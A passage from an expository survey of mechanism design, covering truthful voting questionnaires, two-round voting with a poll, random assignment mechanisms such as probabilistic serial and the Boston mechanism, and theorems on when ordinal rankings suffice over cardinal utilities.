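Schoenebeck and Tao call a strategy truthful if it answers each question correctly, to the best of the voter's knowledge after seeing the signal. This definition works because the questions are about facts. If the interview raises a contingent voter's estimate of the chance that the candidate is good from 10 to 30 percent, the voter may still want to reject but is more inclined to accept than before, so the third answer is correct. Likewise, the two landlords whose sincere votes differed would answer the questionnaire identically. The correct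 answers depend on a voter's ordinal type and signal, given the probabilities that everybody knows, but not on the utility function. A 2024 definition of truthfulness applies the same idea to mechanisms in general.

The mechanism counts the first and third answers as reports of h and the other two as reports of l. If more than half the voters are friendly or more than half are unfriendly, that majority decides the outcome. Otherwise, the department accepts the candidate if the share of h reports is above the median prediction.

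Suppose that all the voters are contingent and that h again has probability 0.75 in H and 0.5 in L. A voter with signal h thinks the probability of H is 0.6 and predicts an h share of

$$0.6\times 0.75 + 0.4\times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

A voter with signal l thinks the probability of H is one third and predicts a share of about 0.58. In a large department, the actual share is about 0.75 in state H, above both predictions, and about 0.5 in state L, below both. With 101 voters, honest answers lead to the right decision about 99 percent of the time in either state. Informative majority voting would be right about half the time in L.

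### Why groups of voters cannot gain by lying

The mechanism enters a prediction of 0 percent for every friendly voter and 100 percent for every unfriendly one. A low prediction makes acceptance more likely, so friendly voters would choose 0 themselves if they wanted to manipulate the result. The mechanism also counts friendly voters as having received h, so they have nothing left to gain by lying. The same is true of unfriendly voters.

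Using the median keeps these extreme predictions from deciding the result. Suppose that 40 percent of the voters are friendly, 60 percent are contingent, and the signals are as before. The share of h reports is then about 85 percent in state H and 70 percent in state L. Contingent voters predict 79 percent if their signal is h and 75 percent if it is l. The median is one of these two predictions because friendly voters are less than half the department, so the department accepts the candidate in H and rejects the candidate in L. If the department used the average instead, the friendly voters' predictions of zero would lower it to about 46 percent in state L, and the department would hire a bad candidate.

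Larger coalitions fail for a different reason. Honest answers almost always give contingent voters what they want, so they have no reason to join, which leaves only coalitions of friendly and unfriendly voters. Because honesty already leads to acceptance in H and rejection in L, a deviation can only cause more acceptances in L or more rejections in H. Schoenebeck and Tao assume that friendly voters care more about the decision in H and unfriendly voters care more about it in L. Friendly voters therefore gain only if the additional acceptances in L are more probable than the additional rejections in H, and in that case unfriendly voters lose. Honest answers thus form an approximate strong Bayes Nash equilibrium, with a tolerance that shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

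The proof uses an assumption about strengths of preference, even though the questionnaire does not measure them. The proof also leaves out voters who want the opposite decision from contingent voters, as tenants do in the housing vote.

A further assumption is that everybody knows how many voters are friendly, unfriendly and contingent. Schoenebeck and Tao show that no mechanism that treats voters alike works in general without this assumption. In their counterexample, everybody receives l in state L, and one voter in six receives h in state H. The voters do not know whether all of them are contingent or a third are friendly. Suppose that a third are friendly and the state is L. The friendly voters can pretend to be contingent and each toss a coin to decide whether to act as if they had received h. About a sixth of the department then appears to have received h, as it would if everyone were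 contingent and the state were H. A mechanism that nearly always accepts in that case will wrongly accept in this one at least 86 percent of the time.

### Is this just the revelation principle?

In 1997, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that majority voting has equilibria that lead to the informed majority decision, in a model with a continuous range of states and preferences. The revelation principle therefore already gave a direct mechanism that casts these equilibrium votes for people. Schoenebeck and Tao grant that their mechanism resembles this one, but give three reasons why it is not the same.

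First, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result is about Bayes Nash equilibrium, which does not rule out deviations by groups. Second, the revelation principle requires voters to report everything they know, including the prior probabilities, whereas on the questionnaire they report only a preference or signal and one prediction. Third, Schoenebeck and Tao's model has a limited number of states, so they can prove results for groups of a given size, not only in the limit.

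The second reason is the most important for the design of a ballot. A direct mechanism needs information about how common each signal is in each state to cast equilibrium votes on people's behalf. The questionnaire gets what the mechanism needs from that information by asking each contingent voter for a single percentage. The first reason became much weaker two years later, when Han and colleagues showed that ordinary majority voting also has good equilibria that withstand deviations by groups.

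### Good equilibria of ordinary majority voting

Han and colleagues use the same three kinds of voters and assume that friendly voters always vote Accept and unfriendly voters always vote Reject. They prove that, in large electorates, a strategy profile is an approximate strong Bayes Nash equilibrium exactly when it almost always leads to the informed majority decision. No group can gain much by deviating from such a profile, whereas under any other profile the contingent voters can all gain by switching together to strategies that almost always lead to that decision.

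Such strategies always exist. If the probability of an h signal is 0.75 in H and 0.5 in L, contingent voters can correct for how common h is by voting Accept with probability only 0.8 after h, and always voting Reject after l. If all the voters are contingent, the expected share of votes for acceptance is 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 percent in H and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent in L.

Han and colleagues show that the tolerance is necessary here too by constructing arbitrarily large elections with no exact strong equilibrium. In these elections, some group of voters always has a reason to deviate, and the deviations can form a cycle.

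The coalitions may include people with opposite interests. Suppose three voters are in a Bayes Nash equilibrium in which one always votes Accept, one always votes Reject, and the third, a contingent voter, follows her signal. The states are equally likely, and each signal is right 80 percent of the time. If all three follow their signals instead, the chance of a right decision rises from 80 to about 90 percent, which helps the contingent voter. The chance of acceptance is still one half, so the other two lose nothing if they care only about which alternative wins.

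These results support strategic voting as a way to reach good decisions, but it is still neither honest nor easy. A voter who received h and rolls a die to decide whether to vote Reject is voting neither informatively nor sincerely. It is also hard to see how thousands of people would settle on a probability of 0.8. A fifth of the voters could instead always reject while the rest follow their signals, but they would have to agree on which voters those are.

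### A poll before the vote

*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difficulty is common. If all voters are contingent and use the same strategy without randomizing, they have only four options: always accept, always reject, follow the signal, or vote against it. None of these is an approximate strong equilibrium in large electorates if most voters receive a misleading signal in one of the states. The same argument applies when signal h has probability 0.5 in state L.

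Han and colleagues propose holding a poll first, publishing the totals, and then holding a binding majority vote. Contingent voters vote informatively in the poll and sincerely in the second round, when they know almost everything that the group knows. Friendly and unfriendly voters support their own side both times, and contingent voters allow for this when they read the totals. Han and colleagues prove that this behavior is an approximate strong equilibrium, and that every such equilibrium of the two-round vote leads to the informed majority decision as the electorate grows. However, they consider only deviations planned before anyone receives a signal, and leave open how to define a suitable equilibrium for groups that might form after seeing the poll.

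They also simulated 50 elections for each setting, with 40 voters played by language models. When a qualified candidate made a good impression with probability 0.8 and an unqualified one with probability 0.6, voters played by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, made the right decision 56 percent of the time with one round and 88 percent with two. The poll did not help voters played by GPT-4o, an older model without such reasoning, who were right about half the time either way.

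Utilities still affect the sincere vote in the second round, but far less than before. With 101 contingent voters and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, a voter who gains 1 from a right decision in either state will vote Accept if the poll shows at least 64 votes for acceptance. A voter who gains 1 in H and 5 in L will vote Accept if it shows at least 66. Before rounding, their cutoffs differ by about one and a half votes, however large the electorate is. These two voters' sincere votes differed when each knew only that their own signal was h, but the poll should show about 76 votes for acceptance in state H and about 50 in state L, so they will now almost always agree.

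## 2001 to 2025: what is lost when only rankings are asked for

Voters with a common goal agree once they know the state of the world, but people competing for the same job or school place still disagree even with full information. Their rankings show that they all want it, but not who would lose most by taking something else.

### A market in chances

One solution is to ask for utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, studied how to assign students to dormitories or legislators to committees without using money. In one of their examples, three people, whom we can call Dana, Eli and Fay, must share out three jobs:

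| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| **Eli** | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| **Fay** | 100 | 80 | 0 |

All three rank the jobs the same way. A mechanism that uses only rankings, and treats people with the same ranking alike, must give each of them a one-third chance of each job. Dana and Eli then expect a utility of about 36.7 each, and Fay expects 60. If Fay took B and the other two tossed a coin for A, Dana and Eli would expect 50 each and Fay would get 80. All three prefer this, so we can call it an improvement without comparing utilities across people.

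Hylland and Zeckhauser's mechanism finds such improvements by simulating a market. People report their utilities and receive budgets of artificial money, which are equal unless the designer wants to favour somebody. A computer then searches for job prices at which everyone can be given the best lottery they can afford and the chances sold fit the places available. In this example, if everyone has a budget of 1, the prices can be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A 50% chance of A costs 1, so each person in effect chooses between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. Dana and Eli choose the coin flip and Fay chooses B.

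Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that such prices always exist and that the result is *ex ante efficient*, meaning that no other set of lotteries would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Ex post efficiency* is a weaker standard that considers only the final assignment. In the example, every assignment is ex post efficient because nobody can get a better job unless somebody else gets a worse one. But even ex ante efficiency does not guarantee the highest total utility. Fisher (2018), in *Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal and Ordinal Preferences*, finds that even when everyone is truthful, classic mechanisms that use cardinal reports can fall short of the highest total utility, as can all mechanisms that ignore such reports.

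People can sometimes gain by misreporting their utilities to the market. Suppose Dana's utilities are (100, 90, 0), Eli's are (100, 60, 0) and Fay's are (100, 10, 0). If all three are honest, A costs 1.875 and B costs 1.125. Eli has a 47 percent chance of getting A and an 11 percent chance of getting B, for an expected utility of 53.3. If he claims B is worth about 77 to him, the price of B rises to 1.31 and the price of A falls to 1.69. Dana can then afford less of B, and Fay buys more of A. Eli's chance of getting A falls to 41 percent, but his chance of getting B rises to 24 percent, which raises his expected utility to 55.

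With three kinds of job, at most one person can change the prices by misreporting slightly, barring coincidences such as two people having identical utilities. In a large group that person should have little influence, so Hylland and Zeckhauser expect honest reports.

They also write that if an assignment is efficient given people's true preferences, it should not matter that some people misreported. They care about honesty because they want each person to have a "canonical" response that depends only on that person's own preferences and the rules. This response is a map like Gibbard's $\sigma_k$, except that it starts from utilities instead of a ranking.

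### Asking for rankings instead

Hylland and Zeckhauser admitted that participants would not know what a utility function is, and that some might lump together everything below their top three choices. Others, like the people in Allais's example, may not judge lotteries by expected utility. Many later designers therefore asked only for rankings.

The simplest such mechanism is *random priority*, in which people draw lots for places in a queue and then take turns choosing their favorite remaining object. It is strategy-proof, but its lotteries can be wasteful even when judged by rankings alone. Suppose two people rank four objects a, b, c, d, and two others rank them b, a, d, c. Under random priority, each member of the first pair has a 5/12 chance of a, 5/12 of c, 1/12 of b and 1/12 of d. Members of the second pair have the same small chances of a and c. Everyone would prefer to swap these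 small chances with someone from the other pair.

In *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) proposed *probabilistic serial*, a mechanism that avoids this waste. It treats each object as a cake. Everyone eats at the same speed, starting with their favourite and moving on to the best one left when it runs out. The share of a cake that a person eats becomes their chance of getting the object. In the example, each member of the first pair eats half of a and half of c, and each member of the second pair eats half of b and half of d. These lotteries stochastically dominate the ones from random priority, so everyone is better off whatever their utilities. An assignment is *ordinally efficient* if no other assignment dominates it in this way.

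Probabilistic serial is not strategy-proof, though. Suppose two people rank a over b over c, and a third ranks b over c over a. If one of the first two is honest, she gets a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If she instead reports b over a over c, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With utilities of (10, 9, 0) for a, b and c, the lie raises her expected utility from 6.5 to 7, but with utilities of (10, 1, 0), her expected utility falls from about 5.2 to 3. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that with four or more people, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, be ordinally efficient and treat equals equally.

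Ordinal efficiency also does not help Dana, Eli and Fay in the first example. They would all eat the same cake at the same time, so each would end up with a third of every job.

### Rankings that work like bids

In 1977 Harvard gave priority to first choices when it assigned students to houses. Hylland and Zeckhauser report that administrators believed many students had listed a less popular house first, because a student who missed a popular first choice could find the second choice full. Boston's public schools used a similar procedure, now called the *Boston mechanism*, until 2005. Each school admitted students who had ranked it first, then those who had ranked it second, and so on, using priorities and lotteries to choose among students who had ranked it equally.

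Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found that some Boston parents paid close attention to the schools' capacities while others seemed to ignore them. The city replaced the mechanism with *deferred acceptance*, in which all admissions remain provisional until the end, so a student whose first choice turns her down can compete for her second choice as if she had ranked it first. This makes an honest ranking a dominant strategy.

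*Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009; final version 2011) argues that replacing the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance can leave students worse off. Suppose three students compete for three schools with one place each. Two of them have utilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0) for the schools, and the third, Gail, has utilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the schools have no priorities, deferred acceptance gives each student an equal chance of each school and an expected utility of 1/3. Under the Boston mechanism, Gail ranks the second school first and is sure to get it, which gives her 0.4. The other two each have an even chance of the best school, so their expected utility is also 0.4.

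Gail's false ranking contains information that her true ranking would leave out. If the other two students rank the best school first, Gail gains by putting the middle school first exactly when its utility to her is closer to the best school's than to the worst school's. The ranking she submits in equilibrium therefore depends on her utilities, not just on their order.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda prove that the example generalizes. If all students rank the schools alike and the schools have no priorities, every student does at least as well in any symmetric equilibrium of the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance. To see why, suppose a student draws utilities at random from the distribution of students' utilities and submits the ranking that a student with those utilities would submit in equilibrium. Her chance of getting each school then equals the average student's, which is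 also her chance under deferred acceptance. Her own equilibrium ranking must be at least as good for her as this random one.

In 2007–08, only 8 of the 26 Boston schools offering ninth grade had more first-choice applicants than places. If families' preferences had been unrelated, about 22 would have. So Boston families tended to want the same schools, though less than the theorem assumes. Many also had priority at a school because they lived nearby or already had a child there.

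Families who always rank honestly may gain or lose from the Boston mechanism. They get a better chance at popular schools because strategic families avoid those schools, but they may also miss out on a second choice that a strategic family would have secured. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda do not recommend that Boston return to its old mechanism, although Seattle did switch from a version of deferred acceptance to a version of the Boston mechanism. They cite Lin Zhou's 1990 theorem that, in general, no mechanism that treats equals equally can be both strategy-proof and ex ante efficient.

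### One more question on the ballot

People cannot trade chances in an election, because the same alternative wins for everyone. Information about strength of preference can still help choose a winner, and Kim (2017), in *Ordinal versus cardinal voting rules*, examines how much of it voters will report honestly. Kim assumes at least three alternatives, private values, no payments, and a *neutral* environment, in which no alternative is more popular than another before people learn their own preferences.

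Among rules that use only rankings, a points system gives the highest expected total utility. The points for each rank equal the average utility of an alternative that a voter puts there. Suppose two voters rank three alternatives, and each has a utility of 1 for their favourite, 0 for their least favourite, and a value for the middle one that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best points are then 1, ½ and 0, which is the *Borda count*.

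In a neutral environment, this rule is Bayesian incentive compatible. The other voters' points are as likely to favour one alternative as another, so a voter gets the best lottery by giving the most points to her favourite and the fewest to her least favourite. Kim proves that essentially every efficient ordinal rule either has this property or has an equally good version that does.

Neutrality is important here. Suppose a voter ranks A over B over C, but is almost sure that the other voter ranks A last, and thinks B and C are equally likely to be that voter's favourite. If she reports her ranking honestly, B wins with probability of about 2/3, and A and C each win with probability of about 1/6. If she puts B first, B almost certainly wins. If her utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, lying raises her expected utility from about 7.7 to about 9.

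A rule that uses a little more information than a ranking can do better than the Borda count. In the neutral example, under the rule in Kim's 2013 draft, each voter also reports whether the middle alternative is worth more than $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. The middle alternative gets about 0.85 points if the voter says yes and 0.35 if the voter says no. Saying yes raises its chance of winning by about 20 percentage points and lowers the favourite's by about 14. A voter therefore gains by saying yes exactly when the middle alternative is worth more than 0.71, so honesty is an equilibrium.

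Asking one yes-or-no question raises the two voters' expected total utility from 114/72 under the Borda count to 117/72. A designer who knew their exact utilities could achieve at most 118/72, so this is three quarters of the possible gain. But even the full gain would be less than 4 percent, and the designer has to know how utilities are distributed to set the cutoff.

For elections with more voters, Kim proves that if all voters' utilities come from the same distribution, some incentive-compatible cardinal rule always has a higher expected total utility than every ordinal rule. The proof in the draft covers five or more voters. Before learning their own preferences, each voter would choose the rule with the highest expected total, because they all face the same distribution.

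### When there are only two alternatives

The extra question would be useless in a vote between two alternatives. As in Gibbard's duple schemes, each voter wants the best chance of the outcome they prefer. In an incentive-compatible mechanism, a voter's expected influence can therefore depend only on which side they favour.

A designer could then replace each report of strength with its average effect and get the same expected total utility from an ordinal rule. Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim proved in 2014 that the best rule is a weighted majority vote, which gives more weight to people who usually have more at stake. But a homeowners' association may have to count everyone's vote equally. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) studies *anonymous* mechanisms, in which the outcome does not change if people swap reports.

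With two voters, some majority rule is still best, though it may require both votes to pass a reform. With three or more, a cardinal mechanism can sometimes do better than any ordinal one. In one example, two members each almost always value a reform at either 10 or −100, and a third at 1 or −1, with the two values about equally likely for each member. Rejection is worth 0 to everyone. The best ordinal rule that treats the members alike requires unanimity, because a lone opponent could easily be someone who stands to lose 100. This rule adopts the reform about one time in eight, for an expected total value of 21/8.

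A cardinal mechanism can also adopt the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which adds 19/8 and brings the total to 5. But the third member, who has little at stake, could then block the reform by reporting −100 instead of −1. Azrieli and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by also adopting the reform if all three members report −100. This means adopting a reform that everyone strongly opposes, but three such reports almost never occur if people are honest. If the third member lies, the reform is adopted when the other two both oppose it instead of when they both support it. These two cases are equally likely, so the chance of adoption is one in four whatever the third member reports.

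The mechanism thus gives the decision to the two members with the most at stake without naming them, and it does almost as well as a rule that can name them. But it works only if the members and the designer agree on the probabilities, and small changes in those probabilities can remove the incentive to report truthfully. Azrieli and colleagues note that cardinal information would again be of no use if the mechanism had to be strategy-proof.

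### The worst case

Kim's comparison uses averages over likely preferences. Computer scientists often ask instead how badly a rule could do if the utilities behind the rankings were as unfavourable as possible. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, use a measure called *distortion*, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006. For a rule that picks one winner from a set of ballots, it is

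$$\max_{u}\;\frac{\text{highest total utility of any candidate}}{\text{expected total utility of the winner}},$$

where $u$ ranges over all utility functions that fit the rankings. The distortion of the rule itself is the largest such ratio for any set of ballots. Each voter's utilities must add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more by using bigger numbers.

Suppose 100 voters split evenly between X and Y. X's supporters might be almost indifferent, with utilities of nearly (½, ½), while Y's supporters have utilities of (0, 1). Total utility is then about 25 for X and 75 for Y. A rule that breaks the tie in favour of X has a distortion of 75/25, or 3. A coin toss gives an expected total of 50, which lowers the distortion to 1.5. Bhaskar and colleagues show that, with two candidates, 1.5 is the best worst-case guarantee that any strategy-proof mechanism can give.

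The guarantee gets worse as the number of candidates $m$ grows. Even if everybody is honest, no ordinal rule can have a distortion below $\sqrt m$, up to constant factors. Bhaskar and colleagues find a strategy-proof ordinal rule with a distortion of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ and prove that no other strategy-proof ordinal rule can do better. In the worst case, then, most of the loss comes from using rankings, and strategy-proofness adds little.

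Much shorter reports would be enough if people answered honestly. Bhaskar and colleagues ask each voter a single question, whether their utility for a randomly chosen candidate is above a randomly chosen number between 0 and 1. A voter with a utility of 0.3 says yes 30 percent of the time, so in a large electorate the share of yes answers for each candidate approximates that candidate's average utility, and the distortion is close to 1. But a voter who wants the candidate to win can say yes whatever the number is.

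The bounds also depend on which utilities are possible. *Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2016) considers people who must form pairs, where both members of a pair get the same utility from it. It assumes that the utility of pairing x with y is never more than that of pairing x with z plus that of pairing z with y. A strategy-proof mechanism that uses only rankings can then guarantee total utility within a factor of 1.77 of the best possible, however many people there are.

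### Can people say how much they care?

Mechanisms that use utilities can do better than those that use rankings only if people can report their utilities. In a large version of the job market, with prices of 2, 1 and 0, someone for whom B is worth 80 loses nothing by mistakenly reporting 60, because the computer still buys B. If they report 40, it buys the coin flip instead, which is worth 30 less to them. Reports only need to be accurate enough to lead to the right purchase.

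In *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) tested this with students at the Wharton business school. They used *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, a mechanism related to Hylland and Zeckhauser's market. Students report numerical values for courses and receive nearly equal budgets of artificial money. A computer then finds prices and buys each student the best schedule they can afford. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) classes the mechanism as strategy-proof only "in the large", meaning the incentive to misreport disappears as the number of participants grows.

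Budish and Kessler had students report their real preferences over courses and then choose between pairs of schedules. The choices showed whether students liked the schedules the mechanism had built from their reports. Experimenters usually tell participants what each outcome is worth to them, but that would have hidden any difficulty the students had in describing their own preferences.

The students tended to prefer their new schedules to those from Wharton's existing mechanism, an auction in which they bid points for courses. They also envied one another's schedules less. But mistakes in the reports did noticeable harm, and students had more trouble reporting cardinal than ordinal information. Wharton adopted the new mechanism, and the experiment influenced how it asked students for their preferences. Because the old auction also required numerical bids, the experiment did not test whether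 either mechanism would have done better than one that asked only for rankings.

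## 2014 to 2026: when rankings are enough

A designer who asks only for rankings doesn't learn how much people care. Sometimes this loses nothing, because no truthful mechanism could have used that information. Aanund Hylland found the earliest general case in 1980, in an unpublished paper. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) states his theorem and gives a simpler proof.

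Gibbard had studied rules that turn rankings into lotteries. Hylland let voters report utility functions instead, scaled so that the favourite is worth 1 and the worst alternative 0. His theorem applies when there are at least three alternatives, each voter has a single favourite, and the rule satisfies *unanimity*, meaning that an alternative wins for certain if it is everybody's favourite. Under these conditions, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, which pick a voter at random with fixed probabilities and choose that voter's favourite. The designer therefore needs to ask voters only for their favourites, not their utilities or full rankings.

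The proof is harder than Gibbard's because a change in one utility could affect the chances of all the alternatives, not just those of two neighbours in a ranking.

Dutta and colleagues start with two voters, whose favourites are x and y. Suppose the voter who favours y values y at 1, x at 0.99 and everything else at 0.5 or less. She could get x for certain by naming it as her favourite, so an honest report must give her an expected utility of at least 0.99. The other alternatives can therefore have a combined chance of at most 2 percent. As her utility for x approaches 1, the chances of x and y approach $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. $\lambda$ cannot depend on the first voter's other utilities, or he would report whichever ones made x most likely. A similar argument shows that $\lambda$ is the same for every pair of alternatives.

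Suppose a third alternative, z, could win although the voters' favourites are x and y. Raising a voter's utility for z never lowers its chance, so we can assume that both voters like z almost as much as their favourites. Let $p_x$ and $p_y$ be the chances of x and y in this case. Now suppose the first voter's true favourite is z, and he likes everything except y almost as much. If he reports honestly, he gets z with probability $\lambda$ and y otherwise. If he instead reported the utilities of the voter who favours x, he would avoid y with probability $1-p_y$, so $\lambda \ge 1-p_y$. The same argument for the second voter gives $1-\lambda \ge 1-p_x$. Adding the two inequalities gives $p_x+p_y \ge 1$, which leaves no chance for z.

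Random dictatorship can be a poor rule. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters have 1,000 different favourites but all put the same alternative second, and that alternative can never win.

The theorem depends on allowing arbitrarily small differences in a voter's utilities. Suppose instead that a voter's utilities for any two alternatives are either equal or at least 0.1 apart. With two voters and three alternatives, a designer could toss a coin between the voters' favourites, but move 5 percentage points of probability to the third alternative if both voters prefer it to the coin toss. A voter with utilities (1, 0.9, 0) might pretend that the second alternative is her favourite, hoping to get her true favourite as the compromise. At best this gives her 0.475 × 0.9 + 0.05, about 0.48, while honesty gives her at least 0.5. If her middle utility could be 0.99, the lie could give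 her 0.52. Dutta and colleagues prove that as the smallest possible difference shrinks to zero, strategy-proof rules that satisfy unanimity approach random dictatorship wherever they converge.

Without unanimity, many more strategy-proof rules are possible. One is the earlier mechanism, in which a randomly drawn voter chooses between B and a coin flip over A and C. Under this mechanism, A may lose even if every voter likes it best. In *Strategy-proof probabilistic rules for expected utility maximizers*, Van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà describe a large class of strategy-proof rules for voters who judge lotteries by expected utility.

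### The same preferences in different units

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, study mechanisms in which small changes in a report have only small effects, without assuming unanimity. Each person reports a different non-negative number for every alternative. The designer may know that some rankings are impossible, but every utility function that fits a possible ranking must be possible.

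A *vNM-ordinal* rule, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, only has to treat two utility functions the same if they rank all lotteries the same, as (10, 9, 0) and (20, 18, 0) do. It may therefore treat (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) differently, which a strongly ordinal rule cannot do.

A truthful rule need not be vNM-ordinal, even though doubling a person's utilities changes none of their choices. Ehlers and colleagues show this with two lotteries over A, B and C, for a person who prefers A to B and B to C. The first lottery has chances (¼, ¼, ½) and the second (0, ¾, ¼). The rule selects the first if the utility gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and the second if it is smaller. If the gaps are equal, it selects the second when A's utility exceeds C's by more than one unit, and the first otherwise.

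A person with utilities (2, 1, 0) therefore gets the second lottery, and a person with (1, 0.5, 0) gets the first. Each lottery is worth 0.75 to the person with (2, 1, 0) and 0.375 to the person with (1, 0.5, 0), so neither has a reason to lie. They get different lotteries even though they have the same preferences, expressed in different units.

The rule can do this only because the person is exactly indifferent between the lotteries. Ehlers and colleagues prove that every incentive-compatible rule is vNM-ordinal *almost everywhere*. The exceptions have no volume in the space of utility functions, just as a line has no area in a plane.

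To see why, hold the other people's reports fixed. Let $f(v)$ be the lottery that a person gets by reporting utilities $v$, and write $v\cdot f(v')$ for the expected utility of the lottery $f(v')$ to someone whose true utilities are $v$. If honesty is always best, an honest person gets

$$U(v)=\max_{v'}\; v\cdot f(v').$$

The expected utility of a lottery is a linear function of $v$, so its graph is a plane. $U$ is the highest of these planes at each point, which makes it convex, like a bowl. Where $U$ is smooth, its slopes are the lottery's probabilities. If a person's utility for A rises by a tiny amount, $U$ rises by that amount times the chance of A.

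Now multiply all the utilities by a positive number $\alpha$ and add $\beta$. The same lotteries remain best, so

$$U(\alpha v+\beta)=\alpha\,U(v)+\beta.$$

The slopes of $U$ are therefore the same at $\alpha v+\beta$ as at $v$, and so are the lotteries. The argument fails only at kinks, where several lotteries may be equally good, but a convex function is smooth almost everywhere. In the example, if we set the utility of C to 0, $U$ is the larger of $(v_A+v_B)/4$ and $3v_B/4$. The only kink is where $v_A = 2v_B$, and this includes both (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0), which the rule treats differently.

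### What continuity adds

If the lottery also changes continuously with a person's utilities while their ranking stays the same, the equality of lotteries extends to utility functions at kinks, because each is a limit of utility functions at smooth points. Every continuous incentive-compatible rule is therefore vNM-ordinal.

Such a rule can still respond to strength of preference. In another of Ehlers and colleagues' examples, A is worth 1, B is worth $\theta$ and C is worth 0, and the chances of the three are

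$$\frac12-\frac{\theta^2}{4},\qquad \frac{\theta}{2},\qquad \frac12-\frac{\theta}{2}+\frac{\theta^2}{4}.$$

Reporting $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$ lowers a person's expected utility by $(\theta-\theta')^2/4$, so reporting truthfully is best. B's probability is 0.45 for someone with $\theta = 0.9$ and 0.05 for someone with $\theta = 0.1$.

To exclude this rule, Ehlers and colleagues require *uniform* continuity. Two utility functions with the same ranking must lead to similar lotteries whenever they are close enough together, and how close is enough cannot depend on the starting function, as it can under ordinary continuity. Ehlers and colleagues prove that every incentive-compatible rule that meets this requirement is strongly ordinal.

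The proof works by shrinking the numbers. Because the rule is vNM-ordinal, (10, 9, 0) gets the same lottery as (0.010, 0.009, 0), and (10, 1, 0) gets the same lottery as (0.010, 0.001, 0). The shrunken functions differ by only 0.008, and shrinking them further brings them as close together as we like. Their lotteries must then be as similar as we like too. But the lotteries do not change as the numbers shrink, so they must be identical.

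This makes uniform continuity a demanding condition. Ehlers and colleagues noted in a 2014 version of the paper that a designer can always let one person choose their favourite lottery from a fixed convex set. The person has no reason to lie, and if the set has a rounded edge, the choice moves gradually as their utilities change. But utilities of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) generally lead to different choices. Dividing all these numbers by a million brings the utilities close together but leaves the choices unchanged, so the rule is not uniformly continuous.

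That counts against the rule only if the size of the numbers means something. Ehlers and colleagues have in mind utilities in natural units, such as the cost of travelling to a new public facility. Two residents for whom the possible sites differ by less than a cent have nearly the same costs, and it may seem odd to give them very different lotteries. But if the numbers only represent choices between lotteries, we can scale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. On that scale the rule with $\theta$ is uniformly continuous, because a change of 0.01 in $\theta$ changes no probability by more than 0.005. The theorem no longer applies after this rescaling.

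Carroll objects that the condition is strong even in the form Ehlers and colleagues use, which applies only within each ranking. If it also applied across rankings, the mechanism would have to ignore reports altogether, because (0.010, 0.009, 0) is very close to (0.009, 0.010, 0).

Even ordinary continuity rules out many simple ballots. When a voter chooses between B and a coin flip, the choice switches abruptly as B's value crosses 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Any ballot with a limited number of boxes has similar jumps, because a lottery that depends on strength of preference must change abruptly when the voter moves from one box to another.

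With several voters, Ehlers and colleagues apply their theorems to one voter at a time. For settings where people receive separate objects, Ehlers and colleagues also assume that a change in one person's report never alters somebody else's lottery unless it alters that person's own. For Bayesian incentive compatibility, the theorems apply to a person's average chances, given their beliefs about the others. The rule in Kim, with its extra yes-or-no question, can beat every ordinal rule on total utility without contradicting the theorems, because a voter's average chances jump when their utility for the middle alternative passes the cutoff.

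The theorems also rule out some natural ways of using utilities. Suppose each alternative wins with probability equal to its share of the total reported utility. If one voter has utilities (2, 1, 0) and another has (0, 1, 2), honest reports give each alternative a 1/3 chance, and the first voter's expected utility is 1. If she doubles her numbers to (4, 2, 0), the chances become 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, and her expected utility rises to about 1.22. The rule is continuous but not vNM-ordinal, so it cannot be strategy-proof. Under mild assumptions about beliefs, Ehlers and colleagues show that always choosing the alternative with the highest total utility is not even Bayesian incentive compatible. Giving some voters' utilities more weight does not help unless only one voter counts.

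### A goal that needs more than a ranking

Carroll starts from the designer's goal instead of the mechanism. Utilities are relevant if the designer wants to maximize total utility. But suppose the goal depends only on rankings, so each combination of rankings determines which lotteries are acceptable. The designer might still have to ask about utilities to give people a reason to be honest.

In Carroll's first example there are four outcomes and one person, who has one of three rankings:

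| Ranking, best to worst | Acceptable lotteries |
|---|---|
| A, D, B, C | a coin flip between A and D |
| B, C, A, D | a coin flip between B and C |
| A, B, C, D | either coin flip |

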